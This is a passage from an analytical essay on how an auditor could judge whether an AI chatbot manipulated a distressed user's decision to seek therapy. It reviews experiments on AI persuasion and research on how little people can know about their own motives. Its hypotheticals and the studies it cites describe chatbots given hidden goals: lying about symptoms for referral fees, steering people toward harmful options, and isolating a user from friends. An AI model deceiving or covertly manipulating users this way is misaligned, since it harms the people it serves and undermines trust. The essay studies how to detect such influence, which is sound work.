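A chatbot could stand by in the same way. Suppose that in version 3 the company has told it to talk Dana out of therapy whenever she mentions ringing a therapist. She never mentions it, the chatbot never says a word against therapists, and she keeps coming back because she enjoys the conversations. Without the instruction she would have done exactly the same, so the difference test correctly finds that it had no effect on her. An auditor who asked instead whether Dana could have chosen a therapist might conclude that she couldn't, and wrongly infer that the decision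 wasn't hers. (Critics of Frankfurt reply that the person standing by needs some early sign of what the other will decide. If the sign isn't completely reliable, Jones could still have decided otherwise, and so could Dana.)

The instruction is still a good reason to investigate the company, because other users will have mentioned therapists. But an instruction that takes effect only when a user raises a certain topic isn't always sinister. Few people would object to a chatbot being set up to show Dana a helpline number if she writes about suicide, although that could also influence her decision to seek help.

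A company could use a backup lie to pass the difference test. Suppose the chatbot lies about Dana's symptoms on Tuesday and she books an appointment. If she hadn't, the clinic would have emailed her the same lie on Friday, and she would have booked then. On the narrowest reading of the test, Tuesday's lie therefore made no difference. The auditor can close this loophole by asking whether Dana would still have booked without anything the company and the clinic had prepared, including what they never had to use.

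## What experiments find about AI's effect on decisions

The calculations above used invented booking rates. To measure real ones for Dana's case, researchers would have to recruit people in distress, randomly give half of them a chatbot that lies about their symptoms, and count the bookings three weeks later, which an ethics committee would probably not allow. Most existing experiments involve healthier people, lower stakes and a single conversation, though a few measured whether people sought help.

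### An assistant with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward harmful options. It scored 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and none for the best option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology research.

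Participants worked through ready-made problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated four possible answers to each problem, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the answers again. In the emotional problems, the best answer was to tackle the trouble actively, which included turning to supportive people. The harmful answers were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. The emotional problems are fairly close to version 3, in which the chatbot draws Dana away from her friends and therapists.

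People moved to a harmful answer in 42.3% of the emotional cases with the second assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%. Giving the third assistant a list of tactics made almost no difference. An auditor who finds no manipulation techniques in a company's instructions therefore can't rule out manipulation, because an instruction that rewards referrals could be enough to cause it.

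The lower bound on the probability of necessity gives a rough idea of what these results mean for one person. At least 70% of the harmful switches people made in the emotional problems with the second assistant would not have happened with the neutral one. For purchases the bound is 54%, but it falls to 43% with the slightly different rates in the paper's abstract (62.3% and 35.8%). The sample was also small, with about 39 people in each combination of assistant and problem type. I wouldn't rest a finding of "more likely than not" on the purchase results.

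The participants' answers had no consequences for them, and the researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. The 70% therefore applies to healthy people solving someone else's problem and is not an estimate of Dana's probability.

### Changing beliefs and changing actions

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another had the same goal but instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group used no AI and turned over cards that argued for one side, so the comparison measures what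 a conversation adds to one-sided written arguments.

After giving their final opinion, people faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could stake a small bonus on the investment they had chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. They could also seek help by asking to consult a financial or health adviser.

| Share of participants, from Akbulut and colleagues' counts | AI told to use manipulative tactics | AI given only the goal | Cards |
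|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked the bonus on the investment | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Agreed to consult a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Gave up bonus money for the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Agreed to consult a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |

(The two switching rows cover only people who began on the side the AI or the cards opposed.)

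The AI changed opinions about investments much more than it changed what people did with their money. Among those who switched investments after talking to the first version, at least 46% would not have switched after reading the cards, while the corresponding figure for those who staked their bonus is 16%. An auditor with evidence that a chatbot changed Dana's beliefs shouldn't assume that it affected her booking as much.

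Neither adviser result shows a detectable effect. For the health adviser and the first version of the AI, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 5. But the AI was promoting a supplement or an investment and had no goal concerning advisers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot tried to push people towards professional help or away from it. It does suggest that someone can leave a conversation preferring a different sleeping tablet and be no more likely to ask a professional about it.

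An AI can change behaviour when it asks for the behaviour directly. AIs got people to give more real money to charity than human persuaders did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026), as Tadepalli notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). This result may not carry over to seeing a therapist, which means turning up every week, because a donation takes only a minute.

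It's also hard to say why the AI had so little effect in the health experiments. The cards there took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, possibly because of its safety training. A more engaging chatbot might have had a larger effect when compared with less persuasive cards. Results also varied by country, with differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US.

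The researchers used another model to identify manipulative cues in the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version told to use them and 8.8% from the other, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with people agreeing with the AI, while those in which it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

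In the health experiments, however, the version told to manipulate got more people to switch supplements. The number of manipulative cues is therefore a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will change someone's decision, but the tactics can affect it. Finding twenty guilt trips in Dana's conversations would support a complaint about how the chatbot treated her, but would give little evidence of whether she would have decided differently without them.

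### Is hidden influence stronger?

Covert AI persuasion can have much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment for eight weeks rather than the usual single session. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

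The two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The covert chatbot had to wait for someone to raise the policy, which many people may have done rarely, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The experiment therefore shows that staying hidden can make a chatbot less persuasive by limiting how much it can say, but not that people are more easily persuaded when they know about the attempt.

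To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that did this by first showing some participants a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. Across two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning gave some protection. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. Neither did removing its instruction to persuade, as long as it could still supply facts and counterarguments.

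Knowing that an AI wrote something seems to matter less than knowing what the AI is meant to achieve. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Their support shifted by nearly 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. A notice telling Dana that she is talking to an AI would therefore do little for her. In version 2, she doesn't know that the clinic pays for referrals.

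Secrecy can thus make a given conversation more persuasive while limiting what the chatbot can say. That limit hardly applies to Dana, because she came to talk about her sleep and mood, and in version 3 she gives the chatbot an opening every night. She also has fewer settled views about clinics than most people have about economic policy, which makes her more like the book buyers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, whom a chatbot steered easily and mostly without their noticing. The 1-point result shouldn't reassure anyone about her case, but it does mean that an auditor can't assume an influence was strong because it was hidden.

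A large effect doesn't show that the influence was dishonest either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both kinds of AI substantially changed people's beliefs, and people rated the one promoting the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. Versions 1 and 2 could therefore produce the same rise in bookings. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

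### A chatbot that raised referrals

The best-known evidence on actual help-seeking comes from England's NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression and lets people refer themselves. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot that collects referral details on a service's website. The study compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an online form. A companion study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, discloses that some of its authors developed and sell the chatbot.

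Over three months, referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others, according to the paper. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent review, gives the counts. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 (17.5%) with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 without it. Dividing the first increase by the later total instead of the earlier one gives about 15%. If the paper calculated it this way, it made the chatbot look slightly less effective than it was.

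If the chatbot services had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 32,500 referrals instead of 36,070. The difference of about 3,550 is roughly a tenth of the actual total, so there is at least about a 10% probability that a person picked at random from that total would not have referred herself without the chatbot. The probability should be higher for someone who used the chatbot, since the total includes people who came by other routes.

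This finding depends on the matched services showing what would have happened without the chatbot. Services were not randomly assigned the chatbot, and those keen enough to buy one may also have been advertising more.

### Removed obstacles or induced demand

A rise in referrals could mean that the chatbot made it easier for people to seek treatment they already wanted, or that it led them to want treatment they otherwise would not have wanted. The first explanation seems more likely for Limbic Access, since people met the chatbot only after reaching a therapy service's website. With Dana's chatbot, the idea of therapy may first come up during the conversation.

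The pattern of the increase also points to obstacles. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% at the chatbot services and fell by 5% at the others. Referrals of Black and Black British people rose by 40% at the chatbot services and 4% at the others. In their feedback, people from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study, similarly found that bisexual and gender-minority participants preferred self-referral because it was more anonymous and let them avoid judgement.

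Simply making referral easier can greatly increase the number of referrals. *The Impact of a Digital Referral Platform to Improve Access* describes an online platform that replaced paper referrals to young people's mental health services in Liverpool and Sefton. Referrals by professionals, parents and young people each rose by between 35% and 37%. (The paper also reports a 71% rise for parents and young people together, but this figure appears to come from wrongly adding their two percentages.) There is also plenty of unmet need that an easier route could reveal. Patients in *Effectiveness of General Practitioner Referral Versus Self-Referral Pathways*, a study of online therapy, had lived with their symptoms for ten years on average.

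Asian and Black patients were more likely than White patients to mention realising that they needed treatment. Limbic Access asks about symptoms using standard questionnaires, and answering them may have persuaded some people that they had a treatable problem. This finding is harder to classify because these people did not want treatment before, which makes it new demand, but not knowing about a real illness is also an obstacle to seeking help. Whether the new demand is objectionable depends on whether the questionnaire gave them an accurate picture of their condition, which can't be determined from referral counts. The comments averaged only 51 characters, so they give limited information about people's reasons.

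Better data could separate the two explanations, at least for a group.

| Evidence | If the chatbot removed an obstacle | If it induced the demand |
|---|---|---|
| What people did beforehand | Many had looked for help or abandoned an earlier attempt | Few had considered it |
| Severity of symptoms | Extra patients are about as ill as earlier ones | Extra patients are less ill |
| First appointments | They attend and qualify at the usual rate | More cancel or don't need treatment |
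| Results of treatment | They benefit about as much as others | They benefit less |
| A random half get the same form without encouragement | Referrals stay nearly the same | Referrals fall |

No single row is decisive. People with mild symptoms are also more likely to give up on a long form, so seeing milder patients could mean that obstacles were removed. The last row is the closest to a proper test, but accurate encouragement can also help someone overcome an obstacle such as shame. Severity can be compared only if every service uses the same questionnaires at the same stage, but the chatbot asks at referral and services usually ask later.

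A third possibility is that the chatbot brought forward referrals that people would have made anyway. If so, referrals would dip in later months, which a three-month study can't detect. The Mental Elf reports that waiting times did not change significantly and that the chatbot had no apparent negative effect on the number of clinical assessments. The share of referrals leading to treatment would be more informative. In a commentary that Wigmore describes for City St George's, University of London, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, calls for further research to ensure that better access leads to good treatment and outcomes for everyone.

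### When people stop using AI

In version 3, the concern is that the chatbot replaces other people, and the most direct test is to take the chatbot away. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A random half had to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. After two weeks, the 14-day group was slightly less lonely and reported seeing more people in person. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give the AI.

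More than 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, so most of this help probably concerned work. A fifth of participants dropped out, and more of them left the one-day group. The experiment found no change in general psychological wellbeing. It is still useful evidence for an auditor because it compares life with AI to life without it and lets people's other habits adjust. The same article describes a weaker study of 248 office workers, who said they would be less willing to ask colleagues for help in imagined situations involving AI.

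Dana could try something similar. If she stops using the chatbot for two weeks and starts calling her sister again, that suggests the chatbot was displacing the calls, although with only one person and two weeks, the change could have many other causes.

### Applying the results to Dana

Most of these experiments paid people to take part and told them what to talk about. Velez and colleagues conclude that such studies probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks this power may be hard to turn into real influence. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are swinging elections, but they apply less to Dana, who opens the chatbot every evening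 because she wants its advice. She is also more tired and unhappy than the average paid participant, so the effect on her could be larger or smaller than the published averages.

AI's influence also depends on the model. GPT-4o, which Sabour and colleagues used, is now several generations old, and newer models may be more persuasive or more likely to refuse. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. An auditor therefore needs results for the model Dana used, with the instructions it had at the time.

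The developer may already have relevant experimental results, because companies often test a new feature by switching it on for a random selection of users. If it introduced the clinic promotion that way, it has run a randomised experiment with real bookings as the outcome. An auditor should ask for those results before relying on any published study. They would still give only a range for Dana, but the range would come from people who used the same chatbot and had real reasons for using it.

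## How far people can know their own motives

Even the company's own experiments would give only a range for Dana, and the auditor may not be able to narrow it by asking her why she booked. She will probably say that she had slept badly for months, the clinic was close, and she had been meaning to do something about it, and she will mean it. But psychologists have spent half a century collecting cases of confabulation, in which people sincerely give a reason that was not what moved them. To the person giving it, a confabulated reason feels much like a real one.

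### Reasons people give for their choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, they asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

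In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across the words tested, memorising such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. These reasons may have been true, but they don't explain why students who had memorised "ocean–moon" said Tide more often than the others.

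The review also describes an experiment in which Michael Storms and Nisbett gave a placebo pill to people who, like Dana, slept badly. They told some that the pill would make them alert and others that it would relax them. The first group reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, supposedely because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and worried about it less. The second group took 42% longer. People in the first group attributed their better sleep to things like having finished an exam. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the effect on sleep, so this example deserves less weight than the one with the stockings.

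Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would. In a later study by Wilson and colleagues, students recorded their mood every day for five weeks, along with possible causes such as the weather and how much they had slept. The students then judged how strongly each factor had affected their mood, and strangers guessed these effects about as accurately.

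This suggests weighing Dana's reasons by whether a stranger could have guessed them. Any stranger would guess that she booked because she was sleeping badly, so hearing it from her adds little. If she says that she rang a doctor's surgery in March and hung up when someone answered, that adds more, because nobody could have guessed it and her phone records may confirm it.

### Knowing what one wants and knowing why

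Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, including what they feel, what they are paying attention to and what they plan to do. Dana can know she wants to see a therapist without knowing what made her want it, just as she can know she has a headache without knowing the cause.

The difference test is even harder for her to apply, because she never spent three weeks with an honest chatbot and can only predict whether she would have booked anyway.

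People can also be mistaken about what they want, at least when they don't want it strongly. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in about 13% of these rounds. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. One participant explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice such a switch.

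In a follow-up experiment, people who had been given the face they didn't choose tended to prefer it when they saw the pair again. Explaining the supposed choice had created that preference, or at least strengthened it.

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could do something like the photograph trick to Dana. Nobody could fool her about whether she had booked an appointment, and she presumably cares more about her health than about which of two strangers is prettier, but the chatbot could misreport what she had said about her preferences. Suppose that in version 3 it tells her, "You said last week that you find it easier to talk to me than to your friends," when she had only said that it was too late to ring them. If she doesn't correct it, she may start to explain a preference she never expressed, and a month later she may really have that preference.

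### Why people think they would have noticed

Emily Pronin calls one source of overconfidence the introspection illusion. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias to decide whether they are biased. They rarely find any and take this as evidence that they are being fair. When they judge whether someone else is biased, they pay more attention to what that person does.

Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested whether people claim to be less biased than others only because they can't see into other people's minds. That doesn't seem to be the reason, since the claim persisted when observers had access to the other person's thoughts. Participants also said that they should rely on introspection to judge their own bias, but that their peers should not. They stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much unconscious processes affect judgment.

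*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She told Requarth she isn't worried about its effect on her thinking because her "mind is active". That may be true, but someone with an active mind also considers the false things she hears. Dana was thinking hard in version 2, and if she says she would have noticed any steering, the auditor learns mainly that she didn't notice any.

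### Why people turn to an AI

None of these classic experiments involved seeking help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by examining when people want help from an AI and whether they know why.

The researchers recruited 50 people who regularly handle email at work and wrote 16 scenarios with the help of a language model. Each scenario described an email that was urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important sender or a less important one, and routine or unusual. Each participant saw 15 pairs, for a total of 750 across the study. For each pair, they chose the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to and wrote down why. At the end, they ranked the four factors by how much each had mattered.

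The researchers used these choices to estimate how strongly people wanted help with each email. This preference had a correlation of 0.597 with effort, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a correlation of about zero with urgency. Yet people ranked urgency first. They mentioned it in 20.3% of the reasons they wrote at the time and in 66% of their reflections afterwards, while only 32% of the reflections mentioned effort.

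Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easy to remember because they are stressful. Being short of time also sounds more professional than wanting to avoid work. Dana might likewise say it was late if the auditor asks why she typed to a chatbot instead of ringing her sister. That is a respectable answer, and on some nights it will be true, but it is easier to give than admitting, even to herself, that she couldn't face explaining it all.

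The paper calls its result a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. Urgency's average rank was 2.06, and effort was a very close second at 2.18. The rise in mentions of urgency from 20.3% to 66% is also less dramatic than it looks. People gave about one reason for each choice, but their final reflections covered all 15 choices and contained 2.8 themes on average. Urgency made up about 20% of the themes mentioned at the time and about 24% of those mentioned afterwards, so most of the apparent change could come from longer answers. Urgency was already the most common reason at the time, so asking people sooner would not have solved the problem.

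A correlation of zero also doesn't show that urgency never mattered. People seemed to want help with urgent emails that were routine and to avoid it with urgent emails that were unusual, though with only 16 scenarios this pattern could be chance. If the pattern is real, the two effects would partly cancel out, and some people who said urgency mattered to them were right.

Believing people also made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally. A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, or about 27 more of the 750 choices than the stated priorities did. The researchers took that rule's weights from the same set of choices, which would have given it an advantage. Nobody in the study had a real email to answer, but the results suggest that people may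 sincerely exaggerate a respectable reason for turning to an AI and play down a less flattering one.

### Influence people didn't notice

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, Science Advances) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on AI influence that ends up in people's own sentences. Participants wrote short essays while an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side offered to complete their sentences.

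In the first experiment described in Dolan's (2026) report, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance. Those who then wrote with the assistant moved away from their earlier opinions, unlike those who wrote alone.

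Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied the assistant had influenced their thinking. Some of them may have been right, because an average shift of nearly half a point could mean that almost half the people moved by one point and the rest didn't move at all. In that case, a majority could truthfully deny any influence, and the experiment couldn't show which people were mistaken. But since so few people reported any influence, many of those who denied it were probably wrong.

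The researchers warned some people about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. An auditor who reveals the exaggeration in version 2 therefore can't assume that Dana's opinion of her own health will return to what it was. This is another reason to be cautious about using disclosure as an acceptance test.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people in a medical task followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of 2,144 people, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had read that its training data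 leaned towards the party they opposed. Perhaps people find it easier to guard against a speaker they have been told to distrust than against words they have partly written themselves. Dana's chatbot is more like a speaker, but over three weeks she too may start describing her symptoms in its words.

### Comparing what moved people with what they say moved them

Most of this evidence compares groups, so it can't show whether any particular person was wrong about herself. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got closer by measuring each participant's opinion several times. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, people read a description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product at every stage, which showed how far each source had moved them. Afterwards, participants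 ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

According to the paper, the summaries influenced people more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases, but people ranked the summaries higher in only 15.6%. The paper's breakdown of the mismatches implies that the summaries had more influence in closer to 39% of cases, so people may have underrated them even more. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

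People were right about two-thirds of the time, whether they ranked the summary or the reviews higher. This breakdown doesn't support believing people who report AI influence more readily than people who deny it. Someone who always answered "the reviews" would have been right in about 61% of cases, so people's sense of what had moved them was only slightly more accurate than giving that answer every time.

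This analysis was exploratory, and the question may have contributed to the errors, since a person can find reviews more helpful while knowing that she decided because of the summary. AI summaries had much more effect when people saw them first, while reviews had about the same effect in either position. If Dana talked to the chatbot for three weeks before she told her sister anything, the auditor should be slow to accept that she decided because of her sister's opinion. However, the reviews in this experiment did change the minds of people whom an AI summary had already influenced.

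People sometimes notice an influence and go along with it anyway. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people with some experience of investing ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For half the participants, it also connected its arguments to personal details such as job, age, income and values, without adding new evidence about the stocks.

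Of the people who heard these tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The lower bound on the probability of necessity implies that at least 41% of those who changed their ranking after tailored arguments would have kept it without the tailoring. People who heard tailored arguments also felt more influenced, rating the AI's influence at an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. But they didn't trust the AI detectably less or think its advice was any less correct.

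Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that recognising influence is different from resisting it. That seems right, although participants may have seen no reason to resist. All three stocks were reasonable choices, no money was at stake, and participants learned only at the end that the researchers had chosen the AI's ranking in advance. If Dana says she knew the chatbot was nudging her, the auditor shouldn't treat this as proof that she kept control of the decision. She may have noticed the nudging, thought it was well meant, and never suspected a clinic was paying for it.

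### The case for taking people at their word

Critics have argued since the 1970s that this research makes people look more ignorant of themselves than they are. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson expected participants to know something they had no chance to observe. Each shopper saw one row of stockings once, so only the researchers, who could compare the choices of many shoppers, could detect a pattern.

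In their 2014 review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that researchers often conclude that people are unaware of an influence because the researchers' questions were poor. A good test of awareness should ask about what drove the choice, before people forget, with questions sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. Newell and Shanks doubt that the stockings study asked about the right thing. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one as long as it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and they were arguably correct to deny choosing a pair because it was on the right.

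In a well-known card game, players seemed to favour the better decks before they knew which ones were better. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions, players who chose well could usually say which decks were good.

Better questions can also help people notice the switched photographs. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure, but a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people detected the switch about 80% of the time. Dana might remember much more about the evening she booked if someone patiently helped her go back over it, though remembering what she thought is different from discovering what caused her to think it.

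Some of the most recent evidence that people can report an AI's influence comes from doctors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians descriptions of difficult sepsis cases and asked how they would treat the patients. Depending on the group, an AI showed the physicians one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or options to avoid. After each case, the physicians said whether the AI had influenced their thinking in any of eight ways.

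Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation were more likely than those who saw other kinds of advice to say that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. They were also somewhat more likely to say it had made them reassess the patient, but this difference could have been due to chance. Their decisions fit the idea that they thought about the advice and didn't just obey it. They chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the AI would have led them to one only 31.8% of the time.

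So these experts' reports carried some information, but the researchers didn't check whether any individual physician's report was right. The differences between groups can be explained without introspection, because a doctor who has just seen one recommended plan can work out that it probably gave her an initial plan. The reports also didn't closely match behaviour. Compared with unaided colleagues, physicians who saw several options moved about 23 percentage points towards the AI's suggestions, and those who saw a single recommendation moved about 19, although the second group reported more influence.

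The critics are probably right that people know more than the early experiments suggested, particularly about what they were thinking at the time. But this is of limited help to the auditor, because many of the questions that matter in Dana's case are ones Smith and Miller thought it unfair to ask. Dana can't observe how often people book after talking to an honest chatbot, just as a shopper couldn't observe the other shoppers.

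### Getting a better account from Dana

How much weight her account deserves therefore depends on the question.

| What the auditor asks | What Dana's answer is worth | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to keep the appointment? | Usually the best evidence there is | Her answer on another day, and whether she goes |
| What had you already tried or considered? | Good, though memory can shift | Searches, phone records, people she told |
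| What was on your mind when you booked? | Fairly good if she answers soon | Messages she sent that evening |
| What made you book? | A useful suggestion to investigate | Evidence that doesn't depend on her explanation |
| Would you have booked without the chatbot? | A prediction about something she never experienced | Her past behaviour, and results from similar users |

Timing matters because people revise their memory of what they used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on busing pupils to achieve racial integration. Several days later, the students discussed the issue in small groups, where a well-prepared student working for the researchers argued against their view. Many changed their minds. When the researchers then asked what they had originally thought, the students remembered opinions close to their new ones, even though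 they knew that the researchers had the original answers and would check. In version 3, Dana may sincerely remember that she never much wanted a therapist.

The auditor should therefore interview her as early as possible, before telling her about the referral fee. Once she knows about the fee, she has an obvious explanation for everything she did, and she may be angry enough to prefer it to any other. If the interviewer doesn't know about the fee either, they can't hint at it by accident.

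"Did the chatbot talk you into it?" is a bad opening question because it suggests an answer, and a proud person will deny it. "Take me through the evening you booked" lets Dana decide what to mention. The interviewer should wait until she has answered before going through specific possibilities, such as her sister, the price, her sleep and the chatbot, in an order that doesn't single one out. It helps to ask about particular kinds of influence, as in the sepsis study. Dana may deny that the chatbot persuaded her but readily agree that it was the first to mention the clinic.

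The list could also include something that can't have played a part, such as an advertisement that appeared only after she booked. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one of them, and many people thought of it soon after Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Maier had earlier given some of them a useless hint, and they credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. If Dana gives the advertisement as much credit as she gives her sister, the auditor will know she is guessing.

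The best protection against a shifted memory is a note Dana wrote before the chatbot said anything. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." A few lines would be enough to record what is wrong, what she is thinking of doing about it, and what is stopping her. If Dana had written in her first week that she wanted a therapist but was afraid of the cost, an auditor in version 3 could see that the chatbot's talk of unreliable friends and long waiting lists was unrelated to her original worry.

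Writing may also make people harder to steer. In a study of 104 Facebook users, people who did some reflective writing were less likely to accept suggested security and privacy settings, whether the suggestions came from Facebook or other users. But Dana should keep her notes where the chatbot can't read them. Rahman and colleagues warn that access to a person's initial views can help an AI persuade them. In their experiment, investors wrote down their reasons before the conversation, and the AI received these with instructions to acknowledge them and, where it disagreed, to point out the main risk of the person's favourite stock.

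Asking people to write down their reasons can change what they choose. Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. The researchers thought they had focused on whatever was easiest to put into words. An audit note should therefore record what Dana is inclined to do and what she has already tried, without requiring her to justify it.

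Few people will write anything down before they open a chatbot, so an auditor will usually have to rely on records they left by accident. In Dana's case, the auditor would learn more from a text to her sister saying "might finally ring someone about this sleep thing", sent the week before the first conversation, than from an hour of careful questions a year later.

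## What conversation records can show

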